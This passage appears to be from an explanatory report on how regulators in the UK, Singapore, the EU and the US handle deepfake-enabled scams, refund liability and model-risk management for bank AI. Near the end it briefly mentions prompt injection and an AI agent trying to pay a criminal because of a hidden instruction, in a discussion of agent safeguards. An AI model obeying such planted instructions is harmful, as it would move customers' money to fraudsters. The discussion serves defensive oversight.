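Supervisors can also penalise firms and fraudsters directly. South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority made online harm, including deepfake advertisements for investments, one of its highest enforcement priorities in 2025/26. *FSCA targets deepfakes in financial scams crackdown* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the authority completed 678 investigations, up from 633 the year before, and imposed penalties of R2.89 billion on 76 people and companies. That total is a poor measure of action against deepfakes, because the increase came largely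 from misconduct by financial advisers, market abuse and failures to prevent money laundering. The money-laundering failures are still relevant, since a bank that lets criminals open accounts under false identities may be breaking money-laundering rules whether or not the criminals used AI.

### Delaying the payment

Scammers depend on urgency, so delaying a payment gives the victim time to think or ask someone. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Under the EU's new payment rules, the bank that receives a suspicious payment will have to freeze it, according to TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees*.

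Delay alone may not be enough, because a victim who trusts the scammer will often insist on paying. British banks interviewed for Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) said they had to telephone customers and talk them through the transaction, which they called "breaking the spell". An authorised push payment (APP) is a transfer that the customer makes willingly.

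### Who bears the loss

The victim authorised the £8,000 payment, so in many countries they would not get a refund. US federal law, for example, generally protects customers against electronic transfers they did not authorise, but not against transfers a scammer persuaded them to make.

The UK has required refunds for most such payments since October 2024. The victim's bank usually has to pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can then recover half from the bank that received the money. The bank in the example would therefore owe £4,000 for a victim who was never its customer. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability made the scam much harder for them to resist.

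The rule does not cover payments abroad, so it would not have helped someone like Deborah Del Mastro, who wired money to Mexico. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, a common route for investment fraud, which is the largest category of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, asks whether each company did its job. It covers phishing in which a fake message or website captures the victim's login details and the criminal makes the payment. The victim's bank has specific duties, such as:

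- a 12-hour wait before a newly activated security token can authorise high-risk actions
- immediate alerts about outgoing payments
- a round-the-clock way to report fraud and block the account
- a hold on payments that rapidly drain a large balance

If the bank failed in one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met all its duties but the telecommunications company failed in one of its own, for instance by not filtering malicious links from text messages, the telecommunications company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. The £8,000 victim would get nothing under this scheme because he made the payment himself.

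EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud* explains that a bank will have to refund the full loss when a fraudster posed as its employee, provided the victim reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The refund apparently does not apply if the fraudster posed as a police officer, or used a cloned voice to pose as the victim's daughter. Banks will also have to monitor outgoing and incoming payments, and PwC Legal (2026) describes strict liability connected with that monitoring, so victims of other scams may sometimes have a claim.

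The bank must normally refund payments the customer never authorised, but it can wait up to 15 business days if it has objective grounds to suspect the customer of fraud, as Freshfields notes. This matters more as faces become easier to copy, because a customer might falsely blame a deepfake for a payment they made themselves.

| | Payments covered | Who pays | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Domestic payments that a scammer tricked a consumer, very small business or charity into making | Victim's bank and receiving bank, half each | Since October 2024 |
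| Singapore | Payments a criminal makes with login details obtained by phishing | The bank if it breached a duty; otherwise the telecommunications company if it did; otherwise the victim | Since December 2024 |
| EU | Mainly payments a consumer makes because a fraudster posed as their bank | Victim's bank, which can sometimes recover the money from an online platform | Not before 2028 |

The EU date reflects the long transition. The software company Finologee expected official publication in the second half of 2026, and most of the rules apply 21 months after they enter into force. The rules on checking that a payee's name matches the account, and the related liability rules, apply after 27 months, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

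### Do shared losses lead banks to prevent fraud?

The British rule has produced the most detailed results. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced it, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days. But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims did not qualify, some because they were disputes with a seller, according to PSR (2026). Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the policy for the regulator, also counted losses that the rule doesn't cover and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

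Refunds themselves only move the loss from the victim to the banks, but making the receiving bank pay half also gives it a reason to prevent fraud. Before the rule, a bank that let a criminal open an account generally paid nothing when victims sent money to that account. Frontier Economics found that after the rule, banks strengthened their monitoring of incoming payments and their checks for accounts that criminals use to move money. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary refund scheme called the requirement "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

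The value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the policy than in the last nine months of 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The firms with the most fraud beforehand had the largest reductions. Frontier Economics treats this pattern as evidence that the rule worked, and the pattern fits the interviews. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often move closer to the average in the next anyway. The rule also applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group.

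Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and compliance. The benefits cover that cost only if the rule caused at least 60% to 77% of the measured reduction in fraud. Frontier Economics considers its estimate cautious because better AI tools would probably have increased fraud without the rule. But scams using international payments grew by £39 million a year, and criminals may have switched to them because the rule doesn't cover them. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

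The evaluation covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it provides little evidence about long investment and romance frauds, whose victims may take more than a year to realise they have been defrauded.

Splitting a loss also weakens each bank's reason to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better identity check costs a bank £60,000 a year and prevents £100,000 in scam payments into its accounts. Victims and banks together would gain £40,000, but the bank that pays for the check would save only its half of the loss, £50,000, and end up £10,000 worse off. It might still buy the check to reduce paperwork or satisfy its supervisor. The bank still has more reason to prevent scams than it did before the rule, when the check would have saved it nothing.

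Singapore's approach gives a bank a stronger reason to meet its listed duties, because one breach can make it liable for the whole loss, but little financial reason to do more. The list also needs updating whenever criminals change their methods. The approach's advantage is that a bank knows in advance what it has to do. It may also keep customers more careful, though there is no sign in the British data that guaranteed refunds made people reckless. British banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour affected the level of fraud.

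The British rule makes banks pay for scams that often begin on a social network or with a phone call. The EU will let banks recover money from platforms that ignored a notice about fraudulent content, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The UK's PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation on the refund policy for December. None of the three schemes charges the company whose software generated the face, which would be hard to do because the bank rarely knows which tool the criminal used.

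### The assistant's wrong answer

No special refund scheme covers the customer who lost £600. She can complain to the bank, then perhaps to an ombudsman or a court, where her case would resemble Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada. Supervisors concentrate on what the bank should have done before the assistant answered her. Their main tool is model-risk management, the controls that banks first developed for the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses.

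A bank starts with an inventory of every model it uses, recording each one's purpose, owner, supplier and known weaknesses, because it cannot control a chatbot that one department bought without telling anyone. It then rates how much harm each model could do. An assistant that gives opening hours needs less scrutiny than one that explains penalties on savings accounts.

People who did not build the model and have no stake in its launch next validate it. They examine whether the design suits the task and compare the model's results with what happened. For a lending model, they can check predicted defaults against real ones. A chatbot's answer may be correct in many different wordings, so the validators need a large set of questions with answers taken from the bank's own terms. They should also vary the wording of the questions, because customers will ask the same thing in different ways.

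The validators might find that the assistant is reliable on fees but confuses two kinds of savings account. The bank could then limit its use by having it quote the official terms or pass questions about early withdrawal to staff. After launch, the bank samples conversations, tracks complaints and repeats the tests whenever the model changes. With these controls, the bank might have caught the £600 mistake before launch, or at least after the first few complaints. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an information paper on practice at banks in Singapore, covers the same stages and has separate chapters on generative AI and AI from third parties.

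### What changed for generative AI

American and Singaporean supervisors responded to generative AI in opposite ways. On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside vendors, but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

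The agencies have a case for waiting, because rules written for models that produce numbers fit chatbots badly, and they have promised to ask banks and others for information about generative AI and agents. In the meantime, the New York office has no model-risk guidance written for the assistant that misled its customer, although other duties still apply, including consumer protection law. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out the problems themselves.

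The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. MAS mainly expects institutions to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, control those risks throughout a system's life, manage AI from third parties, and match their effort to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the board and senior management must set out how much AI risk the institution will accept.

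The parts of these guidelines on oversight and risk-management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Singapore office could therefore run its assistant for almost two more years before MAS expects it to meet the life-cycle controls. Banks can already use a handbook with case studies, published in March 2026, that a group of 24 financial and other companies worked on with MAS.

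The London office may be the first to face supervisory expectations. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model-risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, which probably covers a chatbot's answers.

### AI from outside suppliers

Most banks will buy or rent a generative model instead of training their own. MAS holds them accountable for all AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This is fair to customers, who deal only with the bank and may not know that another company is involved.

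The bank is accountable for the model but usually cannot inspect its training data, and the developer may replace the model with a version that the bank's validators have never tested. The bank can negotiate for advance notice of changes, the right to keep an older version for a time, and prompt reports of incidents. A large bank has a fair chance of getting these terms from a major AI company, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract. Banks can also test the whole application from the outside and prepare a way to switch it off.

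If many banks rely on the same model, one fault could affect all of them, and no single bank can do much about that. The EU has gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities can designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector and inspect them. The law mainly concerns security and continuity of service, so it is better suited to preventing outages than to preventing a model from giving wrong advice about a savings account.

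### When a fraudster deceives the bank's own AI

The two events overlap because the software that accepted the generated face was also an AI model. The criminal misused one AI system to get past the bank's, which failed at its only task. The face-matching tool therefore belongs in the model inventory alongside the assistant, and its validators should test it with new deepfakes as well as measure its accuracy on honest applicants. Frequent monitoring matters more for this tool than for most because criminals keep looking for fakes that pass.

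Under the American guidance, a face-matching tool that turns two images into a similarity score probably counts as a model, because it uses statistics to produce a quantitative estimate. Oddly, the guidance would then cover the software that the criminal deceived but not the assistant that misled an honest customer.

Singapore addresses misuse and model failures within one framework. Its draft guidelines defined AI broadly enough to include models a bank builds itself, third-party tools, generative AI and agents (Genesan, *Consultation*, 2026). That definition covers both the face-matching tool and the assistant. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that the draft also listed prompt injection and tampering with training data as risks.

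Prompt injection is more dangerous if the assistant can move money. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a proposal for controlling AI agents while they work, described in Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, the proposal covers how an agent's actions are authorised, when a person has to step in, and what the bank records about important decisions. These controls would be useful whether an agent tried to pay a criminal because of a hidden instruction or because it had misread an invoice. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether further guidance on agents is needed.

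A bank's fraud investigators and model validators often work in separate departments. The £4,000 that the London office pays for the false account is evidence of a weakness in its face-matching tool, but the bank may record it only in the fraud department's accounts. If investigators passed every confirmed fake to the validators, the bank could test the tool on the fake faces it had wrongly accepted.
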